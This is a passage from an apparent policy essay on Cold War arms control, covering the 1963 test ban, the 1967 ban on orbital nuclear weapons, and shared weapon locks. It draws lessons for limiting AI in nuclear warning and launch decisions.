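- which independent sensors or people contradicted it
- any steps the sender's forces took in response, such as starting bomber engines, and whether they have reversed them
- whether operators have isolated the software, and what they are using instead
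- any sign of outside interference
- a named officer who can answer questions, and the time of the next message

The entry on forces matters most, because a rival may see bombers preparing to take off and wonder why, since it cannot see the false reading that prompted the move. On 3 June 1980, the Americans could have filled in nearly every line within minutes.

The short form leaves out the cause because nobody would know it yet. Investigators took days to trace the 1980 alarm to a chip and never reproduced the 1979 fault. If a machine-learning model made the error, engineers writing the follow-up report might know which inputs produced it but not why. A promise to stop using the model until it passes specified tests would be more useful to the recipient than a speculative explanation.

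A notice sent during an alarm provides limited reassurance. Suppose a warning system reports missiles from China, and Washington asks Beijing whether it has launched any. China would deny it whether the warning was false or the attack was real, so the denial should barely change the president's estimate of the likelihood of an attack. Notices sent before anything goes wrong are more credible. Under the 1988 agreement, a party announces a missile's launch date and impact area a day or more ahead, and satellites then show whether the missile went where the party said it would. For AI, governments could announce beforehand when they plan to feed simulated attacks into warning networks or switch to new assessment software, so that odd behaviour on those days would have an innocent explanation.

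Governments would be reluctant to disclose failures in their warning software because doing so would tell a rival that they may be unable to detect some attacks. The rival could also use an exact description of the fault to cause it again. The form above covers only a fault's effects, not the model's design, training data or thresholds, which reduces these risks but does not remove them. Governments would probably report faults whose effects the other side could see anyway, as Gorbachev did with the submarine, and keep quiet about many of the rest.

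## The 1963 test ban and the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

The scope of the first major nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow also depended on what each side could detect. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons from orbit, although nobody could look inside a satellite to check for one. That ban was possible because neither superpower had an orbital nuclear weapon or much wanted one.

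### The demand for a test ban

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosive force of eight megatons, equal to eight million tons of TNT, but it reached about fifteen. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces an American military study which found that such a bomb could make about 5,000 square miles hazardous to life. It counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. Public alarm grew as the tests continued.

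The Soviet Union first proposed an end to nuclear testing in May 1955, as part of a much larger disarmament plan. Moscow and Washington soon disagreed about verification. In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower that no country could explode a nuclear bomb without others recording it, so a simple promise would be enough. Eisenhower answered that in a country as large as the Soviet Union, only the largest tests were certain to be noticed. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes this disagreement as the most persistent barrier to a treaty.

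In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and called on the other nuclear powers to follow. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American warheads, wanted to go on testing. Eisenhower's new science advisers told him that a ban could be monitored and would suit the United States, which was ahead. He proposed that scientists from both sides first work out what they could detect.

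### What a nuclear explosion gives off

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes the methods the scientists examined.

| Signal | Where it works | What the experts expected of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and pressure waves | Air, up to 30 or perhaps 50 km; oceans | Locates one-kiloton explosions in air; carries up to 10,000 km under the sea | Meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances can look similar |
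| Radioactive debris | Mainly air, up to about 10 km | Identifies one-kiloton explosions | Ground samples take 5 to 20 days and give a poor fix on the place; aircraft do better |
| Radio pulse | On or above the ground | Long range and accurate timing | Lightning looks similar beyond 1,000 km |
| Gamma rays and neutrons | Space | Satellites might detect explosions hundreds of thousands of km away | Untried in 1958 |
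| Seismic waves | Underground | Identifies at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton events | Earthquakes look similar |

An atmospheric test gives off several of these signals, and the radioactive debris proves that the explosion was nuclear because no natural event produces it. A deep underground test traps its debris in the rock, leaving only the seismic wave to detect.

Seismologists can often tell a bomb from an earthquake by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so all the stations first record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. The experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to record a clear first movement before ruling out a bomb. When the event is small, the first movement is lost in the background tremor, and the record could come from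 either a bomb or an earthquake.

The Western delegation calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions worldwide would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. They settled on a system for explosions of five kilotons and above, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil, each with about 30 specialists. The system would still leave between 20 and 100 sizeable events a year unexplained. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these events, look for fresh tunnels or signs of heavy supply traffic, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

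Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could cheat. Scoville came away believing the opposite, because the Soviet scientists had pressed for a more sensitive network than the West was offering, though they resisted allowing foreign observers and aircraft into their territory. Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly leave a moratorium rather than risk being caught in a secret test, and three years later it did resume testing openly.

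### Seven inspections or three

The three powers stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 and began to negotiate a complete ban. Within months the United States disowned part of the experts' report. Its delegation said data from recent underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats called this a diversion, and their doubts were justified on one important point. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes and had classified the work so highly that nobody found the mistake for several years.

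American scientists also raised a real difficulty. When a bomb explodes in a huge underground cavity, the blast pushes against air before it reaches the rock. They calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal a hundredfold or more, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* explains. Opponents in Washington of a test ban took both findings as proof that nobody could verify one.

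In 1960 the United States offered to exempt underground tests below seismic magnitude 4.75, which were too small to identify, from a test ban and to accept about 20 inspections a year above that threshold. The negotiators hoped that a summit in Paris that May would settle the number of inspections, but it collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. In 1961 President Kennedy's negotiators asked for 12 to 20 inspections, but Moscow would accept only three. The two sides also disagreed about who would staff the monitoring posts and whether one country could block an inspection. That September the Soviet Union began a series of 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, including one of 57 megatons, and the United States responded with its own tests.

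After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would accept two or three inspections. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov that Washington might accept two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalled that it was Kuznetsov who had asked about two or three. Whoever was right, Khrushchev had persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three because he believed this would close the deal, and he told Western visitors that he lacked the political support to offer more.

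Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In a joint letter of April 1963, Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, reminded Khrushchev that they had started from about twenty (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They suggested a quota that could be used flexibly over several years. A newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt strong enough at home to propose it.

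The difference between three and seven inspections probably mattered little for catching cheats. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If five of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, their chance of visiting at least one test site would be about 14 per cent with three inspections and 31 per cent with seven. In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites, which raises both figures, but they could also have visited a test site and found nothing. By the late 1970s American officials had concluded that mandatory inspections were worth less than they had once claimed, because no government would admit inspectors to the site of a real violation, and the refusal would itself be the evidence.

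The dispute over the number of inspections reflected Soviet fears about what inspectors would learn. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and he suspected the Western scientists of trying to plant spies. Eisenhower had indeed valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society.

### A treaty in ten days

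On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections and proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a text on 25 July. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, has no inspectors, control posts or international commission. Each party monitors compliance with its own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. The United States launched the Vela satellites to watch for explosions in space.

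The 1963 treaty banned only what other parties could observe. It covered "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests because outsiders could not tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. An underground test breaks the treaty only if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's territory, where a neighbour can collect it. Kennedy argued publicly that any test significant enough to be worth hiding would run a substantial risk of detection. Weapon designers generally need a series of tests, and each one gives the other side another chance to detect a violation.

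The limits of detection explain which tests the treaty banned, but not why it was agreed in 1963. The West had offered much the same partial ban in 1959 and 1962, when the sensors were nearly as good, and Moscow had refused. Political motives explain the timing. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) treats the treaty as part of a settlement over Germany. Moscow feared a West German bomb, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it harder for any new country to build one. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. Khrushchev had also learned from the Cuban missile crisis how dangerous confrontation could be, and both Washington and Moscow wanted to isolate China, which was preparing its first test.

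The line also suited the American military. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could increase American superiority because the United States was better at underground testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it once Kennedy promised continued underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, better detection and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

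### What the partial ban left undone

The treaty ended American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests, which was what the public had most wanted. The carbon-14 those tests had added to the air began to decline within a few years. A US government study in 2001 tentatively linked earlier fallout to more than 11,000 American deaths. France and China refused to sign. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, the last in the mid-1970s, and 23 Chinese ones through 1980.

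Nuclear testing moved underground, where most of the world's tests have taken place. Once the fallout had stopped, the protests faded, and for 14 years governments made little serious effort to ban the remaining tests. The treaty removed the main source of pressure for a complete ban, though it probably did not prevent one, since none was on offer in 1963.

Later negotiators again based the rule on what monitoring instruments could detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Academies, they set the limit high enough to avoid the verification problem and to allow plenty of testing. Both governments worried about exceeding it by accident, so they also agreed that one or two slight breaches a year would not count as violations. Critics said the limit was so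 high that it restrained almost nothing.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, opened for signature in 1996. By then seismology had largely solved the verification problem of 1958. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the record of the treaty's network of roughly 300 monitoring stations. A test that escaped the network would not appear in that record, but the stations did detect all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty still has no legal force because not all of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Politicians had named verification as the obstacle for forty years, but political objections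 remained after better instruments had removed most of that obstacle.

### Article IV and the weapon nobody needed

In 1957, the United States proposed inspecting space launches, but the Soviet Union, which was about to orbit its first satellite, declined. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, military planners began to imagine satellites carrying bombs. For several years, the Soviet Union refused any separate ban on space weapons unless the United States also removed missiles from its foreign bases.

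The test ban changed that. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of a demand for inspection. Garthoff answered that Washington would not insist on inspection. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then quickly and publicly proposed a joint declaration (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). On 17 October the UN General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The resolution was not legally binding, but the United States and the Soviet Union made the ban law in the Outer Space Treaty, which they signed in January 1967, seven months after submitting their first drafts.

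Article IV of the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* forbids the parties to put nuclear arms, or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction", in Earth orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, weapon tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not ban spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit, or long-range missiles, whose warheads pass through space for some minutes on their way to a target.

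A bomb in orbit was a poor weapon. It would pass over any given target only at certain times, it would be hard to maintain, and its owner would have to slow it down and drop it accurately through the atmosphere. A missile in a silo was cheaper and always ready. The U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63, July 15* (1963) reported that the Soviet Union could orbit one or a few nuclear weapons at small cost, but that there was no evidence it planned to do so. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, had already announced that the United States had no such programme and said that nothing would do more to encourage a Soviet programme than an American one. A National Reconnaissance Office paper on a proposed manned military space station quotes his pledge (NRO).

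A ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also faced few obstacles inside the American government. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records senior officials discussing whether to keep the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit, though no one had a clear idea why they should. The Joint Chiefs wanted a loophole for an orbiting defence against missiles, but no laboratory, service or factory yet depended on such a system. The U.S. Department of State's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8* shows that the officials also planned a public statement that would let them withdraw or reopen the question of verification.

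Verification of the 1967 treaty was weak. The treaty opens installations on the Moon to visitors but gives no right to inspect satellites in orbit. The United States did not want that right, because inspections would have exposed its own spy satellites, and it told its negotiators to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, American radars could track satellites but could not distinguish a disguised weapon from a harmless payload. When asked about sending astronauts to look, NASA worried about booby traps. The Joint Chiefs complained in 1966 that the United States had no means of verifying the ban.

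The Johnson administration answered that it did not need to find every bomb, because a single weapon in orbit would not upset the strategic balance. A force large enough to do so would require many launches and much ground equipment, which would be extremely difficult to hide. The administration therefore based its standard of verification on how much harm a violation could do.

### Most of an orbit

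Within a month of the treaty's entry into force, McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had been testing a missile that could put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed one orbit. The Pentagon called it a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System. It could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars, and fly on a low path that the northern radars would detect late. An American statement from the time, put online by the LBJ Library (2025), estimates that its flight could be as much as ten minutes shorter than an ordinary missile's. Nobody could work out the target until the braking rocket fired, about three minutes before impact. But the weapon carried a smaller warhead and had poor accuracy, so it threatened bomber bases more than missile silos.

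McNamara said that the tests did not break the treaty because they carried no warhead, the vehicle came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not forbid development. Some members of Congress were angry, and State Department officials pointed out that nothing in Article IV requires a full orbit. The administration overruled the officials. It later argued that even an armed vehicle would have been lawful because the treaty aimed at weapons stationed in space more permanently. The Space Review attributes this reading more to Johnson's need for Soviet help with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both governments were then finishing, than to the text of the treaty on space weapons.

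The Soviet Union kept some of these missiles in service until 1983 and never put a live warhead in orbit. The central ban survived, but the missiles cut American warning time by minutes, and the United States had chosen to call them legal. Neither side was interested in the kind of weapon Article IV prohibited, and the Soviet missiles fell just outside its terms.

### The allegation of 2024

In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. That April American officials described it as a satellite designed to carry a nuclear device, which would violate Article IV once in orbit. Vladimir Putin denied any such plan. The United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it, complaining that it did not cover other weapons in space.

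American officials also drew attention to Cosmos-2553, a satellite Russia had launched in February 2022 into an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Moscow said the satellite was testing electronics. In April 2025, analysts at American tracking companies reported that it seemed to be tumbling and might no longer be working. They could follow its motion from the ground but could not determine its purpose by radar. The Joint Chiefs had complained of the same limitation in 1966.

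The assumption that one bomb in orbit would be harmless no longer holds. In July 1962, when only a few satellites were in orbit, an American nuclear test called Starfish, about 400 kilometres up, damaged satellites at great distances. Armed forces and economies now depend on thousands of satellites, including those that warn of missile attack. An orbital weapon was nearly useless against missile silos but could be very useful against these satellites, so states have more reason to break the treaty than they did in 1967, though its text has not changed.

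### A ban on machine launch decisions

These treaties suggest that countries should choose limits on AI that let each side check whether the other is complying, and should ban a capability before anyone depends on it. The obvious candidate for a ban is letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

The first rule is of little help with such a promise. A launch program releases nothing like the uncontainable debris and shock waves of an atmospheric test. A state could develop the program through simulated attacks, without the repeated risk of exposure that Kennedy counted on to deter secret tests, so the first visible evidence of a violation might be the launch itself.

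Inspectors could watch an exercise in which officers receive an order, check its codes and turn their keys. This would show that a human path to launch exists, but inspectors would also need to know that no wire or program bypasses it. Baker proposes verifying limits on AI through the specialised chips that train the largest models, thousands of which sit in data centres that inspectors could find and visit. This approach is promising for advanced AI in general, but it would miss most launch software, since a program that orders retaliation need not be large, and Perimeter handled much of that task with 1980s electronics.

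Negotiators could do as their predecessors did in July 1963 and limit an agreement to activities that the other side can observe, for example by requiring advance notice of simulated attacks on warning networks. The test ban also shows the risks of this approach, because the underground tests it allowed were enough for designing new weapons, and public pressure faded once the visible harm had stopped.

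The second rule fits better. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed historical attempts to restrain weapons and concluded that military value is the most important factor in whether states want a limit. Most nuclear powers would lose little by promising to keep the launch decision in human hands, because their leaders don't want to give it up. The exception is a government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders before they can order a launch, as Moscow did when it built Perimeter. The others could largely comply with a ban without outside enforcement, as states did for decades with the ban on orbital bombs.

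A promise that is easy to make also reveals little about intentions, because a government that meant to cheat would sign as readily as an honest one. Scharre and Lamberth also stress that agreements need a clear line, and "a human decides" is no clearer than "in orbit". If software issued a launch order unless an officer cancelled it within thirty seconds, its owner could claim that a human had decided, much as McNamara held that a weapon that completed most of an orbit was not in orbit. Negotiators would find it easier to rule out such software now than after some military had built it and its government had a reason to defend it.

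Johnson's officials could tolerate one hidden bomb in orbit because it would not change the nuclear balance. That reasoning does not extend to a hidden launch program, which could start a war by acting once on a false warning. The incentive to keep such a program might also grow, as it has for anti-satellite weapons. If AI made it easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a government that now sees no use for automatic retaliation might begin to want it, and its rivals would have no instrument like a seismometer to detect it.

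## American sharing of nuclear weapon locks with rivals

A government can make a rival's nuclear weapons safer by explaining how it guards its own. It doesn't need to verify that the rival follows the advice, because it gains if the rival does and loses little if the rival doesn't. The United States did this in the 1960s with the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

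### A lock for weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Western Europe. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but members of Congress who toured the bases late that year found that this custody was largely nominal. By one account, they saw a plane loaded with nuclear weapons on a German runway, with a German pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry guarding it. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without orders. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist travelling with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead. At a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962, its chairman, Chet Holifield, called the American role "just a token custody" and recalled fears of sabotage and of a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied country.

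President Kennedy issued an order on the problem in April 1961, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, a catalogue of presidential security directives. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains the order and a memo in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, ranked four possible aims by difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single deranged person. The second was to meet the legal and political requirement of American control, and the third was to stop American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis or a battle. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available lock would probably stop the deranged person and would deter the troops,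 but that a captured weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

The early locks were simple. Most bombs and longer-range missiles had an electromechanical switch that interrupted the arming circuit until someone entered the right code. Some bombs had only a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Engineers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon, lengthened the code and made the weapon disable itself after too many wrong attempts. One designer described modern locks as extremely hard to bypass.

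General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that installing the locks hastily could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, troops would have weapons they could not use. This worry was reasonable, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach its commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that any unit able to receive an order to fire could receive a code by the same route. In an emergency, headquarters could also give the code to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapons as ready to use as they were before the locks, with the same risks.

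Wiesner expected the full programme to cost about $23 million and to finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it among the government's most urgent projects. But when two NATO members quarrelled in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no PALs, and fitting them took two more years.

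Officials took even longer to decide on locks for missiles in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on the main land-based missile until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, later wrote that the unlock code eventually installed in the silos had been set to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused PALs with a separate family of launch controls. With either device, a code known to every crew would not protect against unauthorized use by the crews.

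### What reached Moscow

In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists reportedly also explained the idea to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, informal meetings of scientists from both blocs. They disclosed that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked. The United States kept the circuits, the codes and the protection against tampering secret, and much of this is still classified.

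Telling rivals about the locks carried little risk. A competent engineer who knows that a coded switch can interrupt an arming circuit can design one without seeing the American version, and that knowledge doesn't help anyone defeat a lock buried inside an American bomb. The disclosure may also have reassured Moscow, which feared German access to nuclear weapons and now had some reason to think that a German pilot could not use an American one on his own.

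Evidence that the Soviet Union acted on the advice is much weaker. Thomas Reed, a former American air force secretary, wrote that when the United States approached the Soviets about PALs in 1971, they were not interested because they relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that Soviet control was centralised from the start. The first weapons were stored as components, and the industry that built them kept them away from the armed forces for about a decade. Early long-range missiles were on duty without warheads. Devices similar to PALs came "much later".

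In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet crews began to look after armed missiles in silos, which changed the Soviet problem. Designers then built a command system that could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime until the leadership sent a preliminary command to open the channels for it. According to Podvig, the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They had their own reasons for building this safeguard, and the American disclosure may have contributed nothing.

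By the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union may have had tighter nuclear safeguards than the United States. In August 1991, plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly seized his instructions for ordering a nuclear launch. A month later, Blair told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet safeguards were "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

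### Russia, China and Pakistan

After the Soviet Union broke up, the greater fear was theft of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which lay in scattered buildings whose guards and scientists were going unpaid. Congress passed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act in 1991, and in 1994 the US Department of Energy began a programme with Russia on material protection, control and accounting. Protection means fences, alarms and guards. Control means limiting who can handle the material, and accounting means measuring how much there is, so that staff notice if any goes missing.

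This help could not be given in a speech, because to fit a radiation detector in a Russian store, an American engineer had to know where the doors were, what passed through them and how the guards worked. A thief or a spy would want to know the same things. NTI's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* attributes Russia's willingness to the "honeymoon" in relations after the Cold War and its leaders' wish to show that the new Russia was an open society. The programmes still had a difficult start, and they should not get credit for everything that went well. Podvig points out that the Soviet and Russian militaries brought home thousands of smaller nuclear weapons, apparently without accident and mostly before any Western help arrived. Russia ended most of the joint security work in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had wrecked relations with Washington.

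American and Chinese weapons laboratories began similar exchanges in the mid-1990s and demonstrated equipment for guarding nuclear material in Beijing in 1998. The work stopped soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Chinese scientists had reportedly also asked about PALs, and the United States had declined to share them.

Sharing locks was also difficult with Pakistan, a partner rather than a rival. *No PALs For Paks* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan PALs after the attacks of September 2001 but decided that the law did not allow it. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistani officials also feared that American parts inside their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. A country that receives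 a finished lock has to trust its maker, but it can build its own lock if it receives only the idea.

### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain this uneven record by comparing historical cases in which the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia or China with nuclear safety, or failed to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, singles out two factors in Ding's study: the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. The more complex a safety technology is, the more closely engineers have to work together to transfer it, and the more each side risks exposing. Complex transfers therefore need a high degree of trust that simple ones do not.

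The history fits this reasonably well. The United States shared the simple idea of the lock with Moscow at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. Cooperation on guarding Russian plutonium was complicated and became possible only when relations were unusually warm. The work with China was just as complicated, and one espionage scandal ended it. The PAL also grew more complex. By the 1990s it had long codes and elaborate protection against tampering, so a country requesting the current version was asking for much more than McNaughton had given away.

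A handful of cases is too few to separate the effect of trust among engineers from that of the general state of relations, however. In Russia both rose and fell at about the same time. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, puts more weight on how governments see their interests. It finds that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to start and last when neither worries about the other gaining more, when leaders take a long view and when cheating is hard to conceal. Sharing the lock largely met the first condition, and Moscow could not cheat because it had promised nothing.

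### Safer weapons in more places

Helping an enemy control its weapons serves a country's own interest, since a missile fired by a mutinous Soviet colonel would have landed in the United States. But a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. This happened to some extent in the United States. The armed forces resisted PALs for years and accepted them partly because headquarters could keep control of locked weapons even when they were dispersed in a crisis to make them harder for an enemy to destroy. If a lock halves the chance that any one weapon is misused, and the government then fields three times as many, the total risk rises by half.

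Something similar could happen with AI. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A military that keeps machine learning out of its warning centres because it doesn't trust the software might start using it if a rival supplied good methods for testing it. The objection is weaker once the other side has decided to use the software anyway, just as the Soviet Union would have kept its missiles with or without American locks.

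### What rivals could tell each other about AI

Locks would do little about the main danger of AI in nuclear command. A PAL stops people who lack authority, but a president deceived by a false warning has the authority and codes to launch. A lock could keep a program without access to the codes from launching a weapon on its own, but not from persuading someone with access to launch it. A rival most needs advice on how warning software fails and how to keep people able to contradict it. The table ranks the possible exchanges, starting with those that give away the least.

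| What one side shares | What this reveals about its own system |
|---|---|
| Design rules, such as giving officers a feed from the sensors that bypasses the AI | Almost nothing, because a rule need not describe any real system |
| Test methods, such as staging false alarms to see whether crews question the software | Which errors the sender worries about |
| Accounts of old failures that engineers have fixed | How an earlier system worked and how its staff reacted |
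| Accounts of recent failures | Weaknesses that may still be there |
| Test results, code or warning data from a system in service | What the system misses and how to deceive it |

Design rules are the closest equivalent to the lock of 1962. Two obvious ones are that no single program should process data from both satellites and radars, and that an officer's silence should never count as consent to launch. The recipient can use such rules even if it doubts that the sender follows them.

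Rules can also reassure a rival, though less reliably. Podvig describes a Soviet procedure under which leaders who received a warning could send the preliminary command and then wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch. Moscow never tried to explain this procedure to Washington. Had American leaders known about it, they might have worried less about a hasty Soviet response, but they might also have refused to believe it. Americans were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

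Accounts of old failures may be more useful than their place in the table suggests. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official and did not tell his superiors. The simulated data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A command post called it off about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed. Twenty-two months later, simulated data produced the false Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. An American engineer who had heard about the first incident would have had good reason to check whether test data could reach the live display at Cheyenne Mountain. But sharing the account would have exposed a Soviet weakness, at least until someone fixed it. Governments can therefore share repaired faults more easily than new ones, which would require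 something like the incident channel announced in September 2026.

Whether rivals can safely share test methods depends largely on how much detail they share. Two militaries could discuss how to measure whether tired officers defer to a machine, and they would not need to mention any radar. But if they exchanged actual test cases, each would learn which false signals the other had thought of, and could look for ones the other had missed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI research in general, assessing whether cooperation in each area would advance capabilities, leak sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It warns, for instance, that evaluating whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may expose security secrets to the partner. It considers research on verification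 and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation.

Existing contacts have mostly stayed near the top of the table. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS have discussed AI and national security since 2019 and drawn up a common glossary. The official dialogue that began in 2026 may go further if it covers model testing, as Bessent expects. But an exchange about missile warning software would need to include the military engineers who work on that software.

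By Ding's reasoning, China and the United States do not trust each other enough to work together on a live warning system. Either could still publish design rules and accounts of repaired faults on its own. The United States published such an account in 1980, when Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate described the faulty chip and the false missile counts in detail. Any Soviet engineer could learn from the report, even though Moscow published nothing comparable about its own alarms of 1978 and 1979.

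## Multiple-warhead missiles and the SALT talks, 1968 to 1972

In the 1960s, the United States explained the locks on its nuclear weapons without losing any advantage. It was also developing missiles that carried several warheads each, and President Richard Nixon did not want to bargain away the lead they could provide. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow opened in November 1969, fifteen months after the first American flight test of such a missile. The two agreements reached in May 1972 did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. By 1975 the Soviet Union was also deploying multiple-warhead missiles, and its largest could carry far more than the American ones.

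### One missile against several silos

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile, each with its own target. The missile's main engines burn for a few minutes and lift a small platform, called the bus, above the atmosphere. The bus carries the warheads, a guidance computer and low-thrust engines. It adjusts its course and releases a warhead towards the first target, then adjusts again and releases the next. The warheads can land hundreds of kilometres apart. An earlier American missile, the Polaris A-3, carried three warheads, but they all fell around one target.

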